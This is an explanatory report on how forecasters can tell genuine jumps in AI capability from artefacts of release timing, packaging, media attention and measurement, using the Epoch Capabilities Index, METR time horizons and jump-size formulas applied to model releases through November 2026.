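# Telling real jumps in AI capability from jumps in public attention

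## What a capability jump is and what can look like one

A capability jump is a rise in what artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do that is clearly larger than expected from their earlier rate of progress. The idea matters most to forecasters, who extrapolate from past progress and need to know when that stops being reliable. People outside the AI companies usually have only a new product or a week of headlines to judge by, and either can appear without unusual progress.

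Fame was a poor guide to jumps in AI capability long before chatbots. Histories of AI often treat AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, as the start of the present era. In *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), the research group AI Impacts compared AlexNet's error rate with two earlier years of results from the same competition. It did not find a ten-year "discontinuity", meaning that AlexNet did not arrive ten years ahead of the trend. But two years of results are little data for estimating a trend, and ten years is a high threshold in such a fast-moving field, so a smaller jump may well have happened.

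### Models, tests and releases

A model is a program that has learned patterns from data and can apply them to new material. Developers train one in two main stages, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, sets out in detail. During pretraining they feed the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio, and adjust its internal settings when it makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Then comes reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the model for good outputs and penalise it for bad ones. (The second stage has other parts too, such as further training on a chosen set of examples.)

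A jump can come from either pretraining or reinforcement learning, and some measurements cover only one of these stages, so they miss jumps that come from the other. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, does not depend on reinforcement learning. The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 reports his example in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have almost the same loss, yet they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's own combined scale of capability. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train o1, an early reasoning model, to work through a problem at length before answering.

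A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Its scores are less reliable than they look. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, treats each score as the joint product of a model, a version of the test, a way of prompting, a computing budget and a judge. The frontier is the best performance any model has reached by a given date, so it can stay flat but cannot fall.

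A model is released when people outside the developer can first use it, either by downloading it or through a website or programming interface. Developers often use a model before releasing it, so the public frontier, which counts only released models, can trail what a company already has. In December 2026 Anthropic published a chart that included three unreleased models, dated August, September and November. The November model scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Most people use models only through products. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a product that combines several models with a chat window, web access and links to other applications.

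### Level shifts and slope changes

Progress can depart from its earlier trend in two ways. A level shift is a one-off step above the trend, after which progress continues at the old rate. A slope change is a lasting change in the rate. A "trend break" is either or both of these. The invented scores below are for a frontier that had been rising by 10 points a year.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
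|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No break | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 | 140 | 150 | 160 |
| Level shift | 100 | 110 | 120 | 145 | 155 | 165 | 175 |
| Slope change | 100 | 110 | 120 | 140 | 160 | 180 | 200 |

The level shift adds 15 points on top of the usual 10 in year 3, and the yearly gain then returns to 10. With the slope change, the yearly gain doubles to 20 after year 2 and stays there. The level shift looks bigger in year 3, at 145 against 140, but the slope change has overtaken it by year 4.

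With scores only up to year 3, a forecaster cannot tell a single step of 15 points from a new rate of 25 points a year, because 145 fits both. Telling them apart requires later scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) includes a test on simulated data in which the rate of progress suddenly doubles, and the method needed around three months of results to detect the change. Detection may take longer with real data, which are messier. Later results can also fall back close to the earlier trend. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was above the company's earlier trend, but Claude Opus 4.7 then came in only about one point above the old line, according to figures quoted in the discussion of *Over eight months of progress in two*.

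A one-off jump and a faster rate of progress often arrive together. AI Impacts estimates that one superconducting material of 1987 beat the previous record temperature by about 140 years' worth of earlier progress, and the yearly gain then rose from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin. Reasoning models look similar. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, compares several curves on four measures of capability. On three of them, it finds that reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth showed no acceleration, but a break could have gone unnoticed because that measure allows a model only five attempts at submitting working code, with no outside tools, and Epoch AI had just a year of earlier data for it. The other three focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers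 and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply, so it is uncertain whether other abilities sped up as much.

*TasteVal* (2026), which compares AI systems with human experts in their taste for research experiments, shows a sharper and more recent change in slope. Its main measure doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3 months since (95% confidence interval: 1.7 to 5.0 months). Even a doubling time of 5.0 months would be nearly three times as fast as the old pace.

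### Four imitators

Release timing can make steady progress look like a leap, or a large gain look like a small one. GPT-4 came out 34 months after GPT-3. After that, according to Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, companies began releasing models almost as soon as they had trained them. By the time GPT-5 came out, the public had already seen most of the steps in between, and a *New Scientist* article described its gains on many benchmarks as smaller than those from GPT-3 to GPT-4. But Epoch AI also compared the models by time horizon, the length of task (in skilled-human working time) that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. GPT-4's time horizon was 36 times as long as GPT-3's, and GPT-5's was 25 times as long as GPT-4's. Both gains fit the longer trend.

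A change in packaging can also look like a capability jump. Packaging is everything around a model that affects who can use it and how well: its interface, price, tools and terms of access. ChatGPT is the standard example, because the technology inside it was nearly a year old when OpenAI launched it in late 2022.

Media attention can surge for reasons that have little to do with how good a model is. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model called R1 on 20 January 2025, and attention peaked a week later amid a stock sell-off. *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment* judges that R1 was "substantially behind the frontier" and attributes the panic to a misleading story about the model's cost, a good standalone app that showed the model's reasoning, and lucky timing. Media attention, packaging and release timing can each look like a capability jump, and they often occur together, so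 a forecaster who finds one should look for others.

Measurement faults are the hardest to spot because they affect the same data that should expose the others. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, revised its time-horizon test, and Costa compared the old and new results for seven models that had taken both. Each doubling on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. Joining the two sets of results end to end would therefore make progress appear to speed up by a fifth at the changeover, with no change in the models. Seven models is a small sample, and the confidence interval runs from almost no difference to nearly 40%. Progress can also be hidden by saturation, which occurs when a test's best scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer separates models. Contamination inflates progress, because a model that has trained on the test's own questions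 scores higher without being more able.

### Three kinds of record

A capability series is a set of measurements of what AI systems can do, on one scale and ordered by date. Forecasters use it to check whether and when the frontier has departed from its earlier trend. One widely used series is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Epoch AI calculates that the ECI frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training.

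Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI has units of constant size, as degrees Celsius do. A higher score is decent evidence that a model is better, but a gain of ten points at the bottom of a scale may not equal a gain of ten at the top. If that is right, and it seems hard to dispute, a "break" is always a break on a particular scale. A series of scores also doesn't show what caused a break. The data for such series is becoming scarcer too. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

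A release history lists when each model became available, to whom and in what form, and where possible when its developer first had it. A forecaster can use it to check whether an apparent jump is really a backlog reaching the public at once. The history doesn't cover how capable the models are, and it usually lacks the internal dates. The missing dates have become a more serious problem as competition has tightened. GPT-4 led the ECI for roughly a year, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), and no later model has led for much more than three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* gives the median time at the top as about seven weeks. A company that holds a model back for two months can therefore miss the entire period when that model would have led, and the public record will show another company's progress instead.

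Attention data are records of public notice, such as search volume, news volume and surveys of awareness. They show when people noticed something and roughly how many did, but they cannot establish that anything improved. *Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky* (Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez, 2026) followed Bluesky posts about five families of models. Posts about Grok, the model from Elon Musk's AI company, rose sharply when a new version came out and again during a scandal that involved no new version. Posts about Claude rose in early 2026, before either of the Claude events that the study tracked.

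Google Trends reports searches for each term on a relative scale, so figures collected separately for two terms are not comparable. *Coupled-NeuralHP* (2026) addresses this by combining 20 rescaled terms into one index. The index correlates at 0.57 with the share of Americans who told the Pew Research Center that they had heard a lot about AI, but that correlation is based on three dates, which are too few to make it reliable.

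### What changes in the forecast

Suppose a forecaster using the invented scale above expects one event when the frontier reaches 200 and another when it reaches 300. Without a break, the frontier reaches those levels in years 10 and 20. The level shift brings both dates forward by a year and a half, as it would for any later target. The slope change brings the first forward by four years, to year 6, and the second by nine, to year 11. A forecaster who mistakes a slope change for a level shift will therefore predict dates that are too late, and the error grows for more distant targets. The opposite mistake produces forecasts that are far too early.

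*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) documents that the leading developers' thresholds for automated AI research refer to an acceleration of progress. Mistaking a one-off step for a new rate could therefore set off a false alarm. The paper also warns against continually updating the baseline. If progress keeps accelerating and the analyst keeps refitting the trend, each faster rate becomes the new baseline and the analyst never sees a break.

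A jump in attention alone should not change the forecaster's estimate of either date. Attention may later draw in money that pays for more computing power, or lead to regulation that slows development. The forecaster should then revise the estimates when the money or regulation arrives.

A forecaster who suspects a jump can work in this order:

1. Build a capability series, with the version and conditions of each test written down.
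2. Measure how far the new result lies above the earlier trend, and test for a level shift and a slope change.
3. Compare several measures, and find out why any of them disagree.
4. Correct for release dates, including models that companies held back or released in a bunch.
5. Separate the model's contribution from that of the product and of extra spending.
6. Read the attention data, and keep them out of the estimate of capability.
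7. Change the forecast, and any warning signs agreed in advance, only as far as the surviving evidence supports.

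## Building a record of capability that can show a jump

A forecaster needs several years of earlier results to judge whether a new one is a jump. Few tests stay useful that long. Models from three years ago would have scored near zero on a test that separates today's best models, and every new model now gets nearly full marks on the tests that separated those older ones. Forecasters therefore combine many tests into one series, using a method educational testers developed to compare pupils who had sat different exams.

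### Putting different tests on one scale

Item response theory uses a table of right and wrong answers to estimate each test taker's ability and each question's difficulty together. *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?* (2026), which applies the method to robots, traces it to work by Rasch in 1960 and Birnbaum in 1968. The method has the same mathematical form as the Elo ratings of chess players. A model's chance of answering correctly depends on the gap between its ability and the question's difficulty, just as a chess player's chance of success depends on the gap between their rating and their opponent's.

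A common version is the two-parameter logistic model:

P(correct) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here P(correct) is the probability that a model answers a question correctly. The model's ability is θ (theta), and the question's difficulty is b, measured in the same units. The question's discrimination, a, determines how steeply the probability rises as ability passes difficulty. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When ability equals difficulty, the probability of a correct answer is 50%.

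Suppose that a model's ability rises from 0 to 1, and that a = 1 for every question.

| Question | Difficulty (b) | Chance before | Chance after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | −3 | 95% | 98% | 3 points |
| Medium | 0 | 50% | 73% | 23 points |
| Hard | 3 | 5% | 12% | 7 points |

The model improved by the same amount in every row, with its odds of success rising by a factor of about 2.7. On the easy questions, for instance, the odds rose from 20:1 to about 55:1. This improvement would look like a leap to someone who had only the medium questions and a stall to someone who had only the easy ones.

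The effect of a gain in ability also depends on the question's discrimination, a. The same gain raises the chance of answering the medium question correctly from 50% to 88% if a = 2, but only to 62% if a = 0.5. A test with high discrimination is very informative about models near its own level and nearly useless for all others.

Separate tests can share a scale if they overlap, as when one model takes both. If each test is treated as one big question with a = 1, and an older model scores 50% on an old test and 5% on a new one, then the new test is about 3 units harder. A newer model that takes only the new test and scores 50% is therefore about 3 units above the older model. The formula predicts that it would score about 95% on the old test.

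This also shows that a link between two tests is fragile when few models have taken both. If the older model's true score on the new test were 2% instead of 5%, the new test would be 3.9 units harder, and the newer model would move up by 0.9 units even though its own score had not changed. With many models on both tests, such errors partly cancel out.

The formula assumes that scores can run from 0% to 100%, which is often untrue. Random guessing on four-option questions earns 25%, and errors in the answer key can keep even a perfect model below 100%. For one of its indices, Epoch AI corrects for both by subtracting the guessing rate from the score and dividing the result by the difference between the highest attainable score and the guessing rate. With a guessing rate of 25% and a ceiling of 95%, a raw score of 60% becomes 50%.

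### How Epoch AI builds the ECI

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the same equation, with a whole benchmark in place of a single question. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which describes the method, used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Those scores cover less than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, so the index relies heavily on different models having benchmarks in common. The researchers left out any model with results on three benchmarks or fewer.

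A computer then searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones, by minimising the squared errors plus a mild penalty on extreme values. Many answers fit equally well, because the predictions stay the same if you add the same number to every ability and difficulty, or if you stretch the scale and flatten the slopes to match. The researchers settled this by fixing one benchmark, WinoGrande, at difficulty 0 and slope 1. Epoch AI publishes the index on a more readable scale, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores about 130 and GPT-5 about 150. Because the zero point is arbitrary, these scores don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable.

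The fit does not use release dates, so any trend over time comes from the scores. In the original data, the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. The results also agree fairly well with METR's time horizons. A straight-line relation between ability and the logarithm of the time horizon accounts for 85% of the variation (R² = 0.85). On that relation, a rise of 0.55 units a year corresponds to a time horizon that doubles about every four months.

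A single number per model hides differences between benchmarks. Claude models did better than the index predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. For Gemini models it was roughly the reverse. The index also probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks when nearly every model scores close to zero, because those scores give the fit little information. Later scores can correct this, but they can also shift the estimates for older models, because all the estimates are fitted together. A forecaster should save a dated copy of the index before a big release, because the estimate of the earlier trend may change afterward.

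### How METR derives a time horizon

METR measures difficulty with a clock. Its tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the procedure has four steps:

1. Skilled professionals attempt each task, typically about four times in all, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks it lacks valid times and uses an expert's estimate.
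2. An AI system gets the same instructions, along with software that lets it use tools, and makes six separate runs at each task. Reviewers look for cheating and check that the model had a large enough budget.
3. METR fits a logistic curve to the results: log-odds of success = α − β log₂(t), where t is the human time, α reflects the model's ability and β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer.
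4. The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which the curve crosses 50%, which is where log₂(t) = α/β.

If each doubling of task length halves the odds of success, a model with a 50% time horizon of four hours has even odds on four-hour tasks, 2 to 1 odds on two-hour tasks and 4 to 1 odds on one-hour tasks. Odds of 4 to 1 are an 80% chance, so the model's 80% time horizon is one hour, and headlines about "four-hour tasks" and "one-hour tasks" can both describe it.

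A time horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the AI spends on them. AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. These people are new to the task, like a freelancer on the first day, and someone who knew the project would often need less time. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success varies from one task to another. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

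*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) points out that the time-horizon method is item response theory with human time as the measure of difficulty. Using human time gives the scale a unit that people understand, but it adds the assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI system by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems by fitting a curve that could bend to match the data. The curve is almost flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task is barely harder for an AI system than a 2-minute one. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains and look identical on METR's chart.

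### The November 2026 results

METR had been running short of hard tasks. Its *Progress Report* (2025) notes that most of the tasks behind the original results took people eight hours or less, and that frontier models could already complete many of them. In May 2026, METR added a warning to its chart that values above 16 hours were unreliable.

In November Kinniment and colleagues published results that include new, harder tasks. Public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, up from about an hour in March 2025. The time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, which means it is growing roughly tenfold a year.

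The fall in the estimated doubling time from 4.3 months to 3.6 is by itself weak evidence that progress has sped up, because the estimate fell by more after an earlier change of tasks. In January METR (2026) expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. The estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, or about 4.3 months, mostly without any new models. Running the same models on the old and new tasks would give much better evidence of whether progress has sped up.

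The length of the time horizon is far less certain than its growth rate. In March, METR (2026) estimated that the choice of tasks alone often makes the length uncertain by a factor of two in each direction. For an estimate of 27 hours, that would mean a range of about 14 to 54 hours, although the added long tasks may have narrowed it. Fitting other reasonable curves also lowers the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raises their 80% time horizons by up to 100%.

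The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried that uncertainty through the whole calculation. The confidence intervals on the time horizons widened by 14%, and counting failed human attempts raised the time horizons by 28–47%, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. This makes sense because an error that multiplies every time horizon by the same amount shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope, which could happen if METR had assigned its best people to the hardest tasks. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

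Results are weaker where the work depends on judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But on the design tasks, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 rate "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below" it.

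Ordinary office work shows a similar gap. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, including the two models at the top of the ECI. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares time horizons estimated from ECI scores with those OpenAI and Google report for their internal work. At 80% success, the estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Much of that may be the difference between tidy test tasks and messy real ones, which would matter little for spotting a jump if it stayed constant. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict. If that holds up, a jump on METR's chart may correspond to a smaller jump in practical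 work.

### Faults that create or hide jumps

**Saturation.** Near the top of a test, large gains in ability produce small gains in score. Under the formula above, a model needs about as much extra ability to go from 95% to 98% as to go from 50% to 73%. A few faulty questions can also hide real differences between models. If 2% of the answer keys are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 98%, and the chart stays flat after that even if later models are more capable. When testers switch to a harder test, progress becomes visible again, and a reader may mistake the change of test for a breakthrough.

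All-or-nothing scoring can make steady improvement look like years of failure followed by a sudden leap. Suppose a problem has ten steps and a model earns credit only when it gets all ten right. If the steps are independent, a model that is right 70% of the time on each step solves 3% of the problems. At 80% per step it solves 11%, at 90% it solves 35%, and at 99% it solves 90%.

Scoring rules were at the centre of a dispute over "emergent abilities". In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues collected tasks, including arithmetic, on which smaller models performed at about chance and larger ones suddenly did well. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring was responsible for many of these jumps. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the supposed cases appeared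 under two scoring rules, neither of which gave credit for a near miss. When they rescored arithmetic answers from the GPT-3 family by how far each was from the correct string of digits, performance improved smoothly instead of jumping. They also produced artificial jumps in image-processing models by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

Wei replied that people often want exact answers, since a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) then found tasks on which models did no better than chance until their pretraining loss fell below a certain level, even with scoring that gave partial credit. So scoring explains many of the leaps but probably not all of them. Forecasters can use full-success scores to see when a model becomes useful for a task, and partial-credit scores to get some warning that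 this is about to happen.

**Contamination.** A model that can answer half the questions on a test will score 60% if it saw a fifth of them, with answers, during training and gets all of those and half of the others right. With a = 1, that is a false gain of 0.4 units. If the leak affects every new model from a certain date, it looks exactly like a level shift. The usual defence is to keep questions private or write new ones after the model's training ends. METR keeps about 85% of its tasks private.

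Changing the set of tasks can substantially alter a trend, as METR's January expansion of its tasks shows. An index such as the ECI is less affected because it estimates how hard each new benchmark is, but its mix of benchmarks can still shift. If most of the additions are programming tests, the index gradually comes to measure programming more than general capability, and a model that is especially good at programming rises above the old trend.

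**Bigger budgets and better tools.** A newer model often gets more computing time, more attempts or better software around it. A model that solves a problem 30% of the time would solve it at least once in five independent attempts 83% of the time, so a test that counts the best attempt can show a leap with no change in the model. Real attempts are less independent, so extra ones help less than this calculation suggests. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data were all successes or all failures, against about 60% expected from independent runs. METR chooses the surrounding software separately for each model. This is fair to the model, but it means that METR's series tracks the best available combination of model and tools. Many of the scores that the ECI takes from outside sources also come from different set-ups.

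### Do the units mean anything?

The logistic model illustrates the objection that AI scales lack units of constant size. In the table above, going from 50% to 73% counts as one unit only because the logistic curve defines it that way. Another S-shaped curve might fit the scores about as well and space the models differently. Even a perfect scale of the chance of answering mathematics questions correctly might not rise in proportion to mathematical ability.

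How large a jump in time horizon looks depends on the scale, even though an hour is a fixed unit. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. Measured in minutes, that single update was a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Measured in doublings, it was 1.3, which is large but ordinary. Few people would accept the first description, and the second depends on choosing to count in doublings. People may also take exponentially longer as tasks get harder for them, in which case steady progress by AI systems would show up as exponential growth in human time.

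The ECI and the time horizon both sped up in 2024, but the two accelerations may share one artefact, so they may not be the separate pieces of evidence that forecasters often take them for. Many new benchmarks appeared that year in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which companies were training the new reasoning models to do. The slopes of these benchmarks are on average about 50% steeper than those of older ones. METR's series also combines different kinds of test, with its shortest tasks coming from a set of very simple actions and most of the longer ones from another set. Long tasks chain many steps together, so, as with all-or-nothing scoring, a small gain per step becomes a large gain in success. Frontier models moved from the first set to the second at about the time the trend bent upwards. Steady progress could therefore have produced some bend in both series.

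How much of the 2024 acceleration this explains is unknown. The ECI estimates a separate slope for each benchmark, which should remove the effect if every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve, but they follow it only approximately. WeirdML was the only measure on which Epoch AI found no acceleration. That result is consistent with an artefact, but also with Epoch AI's own explanation that the test gives models few attempts and no tools. Nguyen and Fithian estimated the ability of each AI system without converting it to human time, and after rescaling, their results matched METR's time horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). The trend therefore does not depend on that conversion. Their estimates use the same tasks, however, so any fault in how METR put the task set together would affect them too.

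The order of models largely holds despite the objection. Comparisons between neighbouring parts of a scale are also fairly safe, because the units have less room to change. A forecast such as "the frontier will reach 180 on the ECI by next June" can still be tested, since it concerns the scale itself. The claims to give up are that a model is "twice as capable", or that one leap was bigger than another at the far end of the scale.

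A forecaster can also check whether the scale or the models caused a bend by comparing companies, since they reach the same score on different dates. If the scale caused it, each company's line should bend at that score. If a change in how companies build models caused it, each line should bend when that company adopts the new method, whatever its score at the time. This check needs long records from several companies and works best alongside formal tests for a break.

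### Choosing a series

Nguyen and Fithian propose five questions for any scale that expresses AI ability in outside units such as human time. They ask whether the tasks represent real ones, whether one number per model is enough, whether the outside unit has a clear meaning and good measurements behind it, whether it predicts success, and whether it does so equally well along the whole scale. For spotting jumps, a practical checklist would be:

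1. **Match the series to the forecast.** Use programming results for a forecast about programming, and look for a separate measure if the forecast depends on judgment.
2. **Check the room at both ends.** The best model should score well below the real maximum, and the older models should score clearly above the guessing rate.
3. **Look for overlap.** Several models from before and after the suspected jump should have taken the same tests.
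4. **Hold the conditions steady.** Write down the test version, tools, number of attempts and computing budget for every score, and set aside scores that lack them.
5. **Prefer private or newly written questions.** If only public ones exist, look for a private test of the same skill and compare the gains.
6. **Keep partial credit next to full success.** A leap in one without the other needs an explanation before it goes into a forecast.
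7. **Read the interval before the headline figure.** With time horizons, put more weight on the doubling time than on the exact number of hours.
8. **Never join two versions end to end.** Use models that took both versions to convert one into the other, and save a dated copy of the series before each major release.

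## Measuring the size of a jump and testing for a break

A forecaster with a sound capability series can measure a jump by how far ahead of schedule it arrived. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives a simple formula that works for any technology with a record of past progress:

jump size = (new value − last value) ÷ past yearly rate − years elapsed

Suppose a technology reached 600 units five years ago, had been improving by two units a year, and now reaches 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. Only five years have passed, so the jump is 95 years of extra progress.

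Because the formula subtracts the elapsed time, progress that only catches up with the earlier trend does not count as a jump. If the same technology had been stuck at 600 for a century and then reached 800, the jump would be zero. People used to the standstill would still be surprised, as they might be by a big AI release after a quiet year.

Choosing the past rate takes the most judgment. AI Impacts averaged progress over a selected period of earlier results, and assumed a straight line or a steady exponential unless the data clearly had another shape. This choice can greatly change the result. If ships had been growing exponentially, the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship of the 1850s, was around 400 years ahead of its time. But the size of warships, which AI Impacts used as a stand-in for all ships, had followed an even steeper curve, and against that curve the *Great Eastern* was only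 11 to 13 years early.

When a measure grows exponentially, as the time horizon does, the forecaster counts doublings instead of units. Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was 1.3 doublings longer than Opus 4.5's, which is 5.6 months of progress at 4.3 months per doubling. Anthropic released the two models 2.4 months apart, so the jump between them was 3.2 months of extra progress.

AI Impacts called a jump "substantial" if it equaled at least ten years of progress and "large" if it equaled at least a hundred. A researcher also judged whether each jump was "robust", meaning a clear departure from an established trend. When earlier results are few or scattered, a new one can land far from the best-fitting line without being very surprising.

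### Jumps in other technologies

AI Impacts examined 38 trends, including bridge spans, explosives and chess programs. It found 63 events that produced substantial jumps. Ten of these events produced a jump that was both large and robust. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per unit of weight. The ratings of the best chess programs had no jump of more than ten years between 1984 and 2018.

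These figures overstate how common jumps are, because the researchers went looking for them. They asked for examples on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty, and searched for images of abrupt graphs. Of the 38 trends, 12 had at least one large, robust jump, and AI Impacts treats that share as a loose upper bound for similar technologies. (It may have missed some jumps in trends that it studied only for short periods.)

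The number of jumps also varied with the kind of measure. Trends in a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship or the height of a building, averaged 4.6 substantial jumps each. Trends closer to the product's purpose, such as the amount of cotton one person could clean in a day, averaged 0.3. Only six trends were of the second kind, but the difference makes sense, because someone can build a very large ship without building a better one. If the same holds for AI, a jump on one narrow test should be less surprising and less informative than a jump on a broad index.

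Like the superconductor of 1987, the Fairey Delta 2, a British jet, marked the start of faster progress. When it set the airspeed record in 1956, it was 19 years ahead of the trend. The record had been rising by 16 miles per hour a year, and afterwards it rose by 129 a year. A forecaster who has just seen a jump should therefore take seriously the possibility that the rate of progress has changed.

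### The record of November 2026

The ten-year threshold is of little use for AI, and months are a better unit for measuring jumps. At the recent rate of about 14 points a year, a ten-year jump on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) would be 140 points, nearly three times the whole rise since GPT-4.

Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the ECI, according to *The Epoch Brief*, and the earlier record was 169, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At 14 points a year, a gain of five points is 4.3 months of progress. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, as Voss (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops AI Index as MMLU Loses Relevance*, notes. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra at the start of September, going by a launch-day review in Latent Space. That leaves about 2.2 months to subtract:

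5 ÷ 14 × 12 − 2.2 = 2.1 months

Because of rounding alone, the jump could be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.9 months if each published score is off by up to half a point.

A forecaster can judge whether 2.1 months is a lot by applying the same formula to earlier records. The scores and dates below come from Epoch AI data downloaded on 1 September 2026. The last column uses 14 points a year for every record, and a minus sign means the record came late.

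| Released | Model | ECI | Jump (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 Sep 2024 | o1-mini | 136.6 | – |
| 17 Dec 2024 | o1 | 142.7 | +2.0 |
| 31 Mar 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.6 | −1.7 |
| 16 Apr 2025 | o3 | 147.1 | +1.6 |
| 10 Jun 2025 | o3-pro | 147.5 | −1.4 |
| 7 Aug 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | +0.2 |
| 7 Oct 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 150.3 | −1.8 |
| 18 Nov 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | +1.0 |
| 11 Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | +1.0 |
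| 5 Feb 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 156.2 | −0.9 |
| 5 Mar 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.6 | +1.1 |
| 23 Apr 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | +1.1 |
| 9 Jun 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | −0.9 |

Fable 5.2's jump is about as big as the largest one in the table, but much smaller than o1-mini's at the start of the reasoning era. The record before o1-mini was 130, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had set less than three months earlier, and the frontier was then rising by only about 6 points a year. At that rate, the frontier would have reached o1-mini's score more than ten months later than it did.

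The formula compares a model only with the previous record, so it can mislead when that record was above or below the trend. Gemini 3 Pro counts as a jump of one month even though it was about a point below the trend line, because the previous record, GPT-5 Pro, was further below it. A model's distance from the trend line is therefore a useful second check. Epoch AI's line, fitted before GPT-6 Astra came out, predicts a score of about 168 on the day Fable 5.2 was released. Fable 5.2 scored 174, which is six points above the line, or about five months ahead. GPT-6 Astra accounts for more than half of that lead, since it was already nearly four points above the line.

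Epoch AI also publishes a range around the trend line, which gives a numerical check on whether a jump is robust. AI Impacts relied on judgment for this. To calculate the range, Epoch AI refits the trend to 500 resampled versions of the index and adds the usual scatter of records around the line. If the trend continues, 90% of new records should fall inside the range. For 9 November it ran from about 164 to 174, so Fable 5.2 was at the upper edge. Even without a break in the trend, one record in 20 should land above the range by chance, or roughly one every three years at the current rate of about seven records a year.

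Even this may exaggerate how unusual the result was, because the index has changed since Epoch AI drew the line. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 166, three points below the later figure, because new test results can change old scores. If Fable 5.2's score includes a similar shift, it would have been about 171 on the older version, well inside the range. Mixing versions distorts the jump formula even more. Subtracting GPT-6 Astra's old 166 from Fable 5.2's new 174 would give a jump of 4.7 months, more than double the correct figure.

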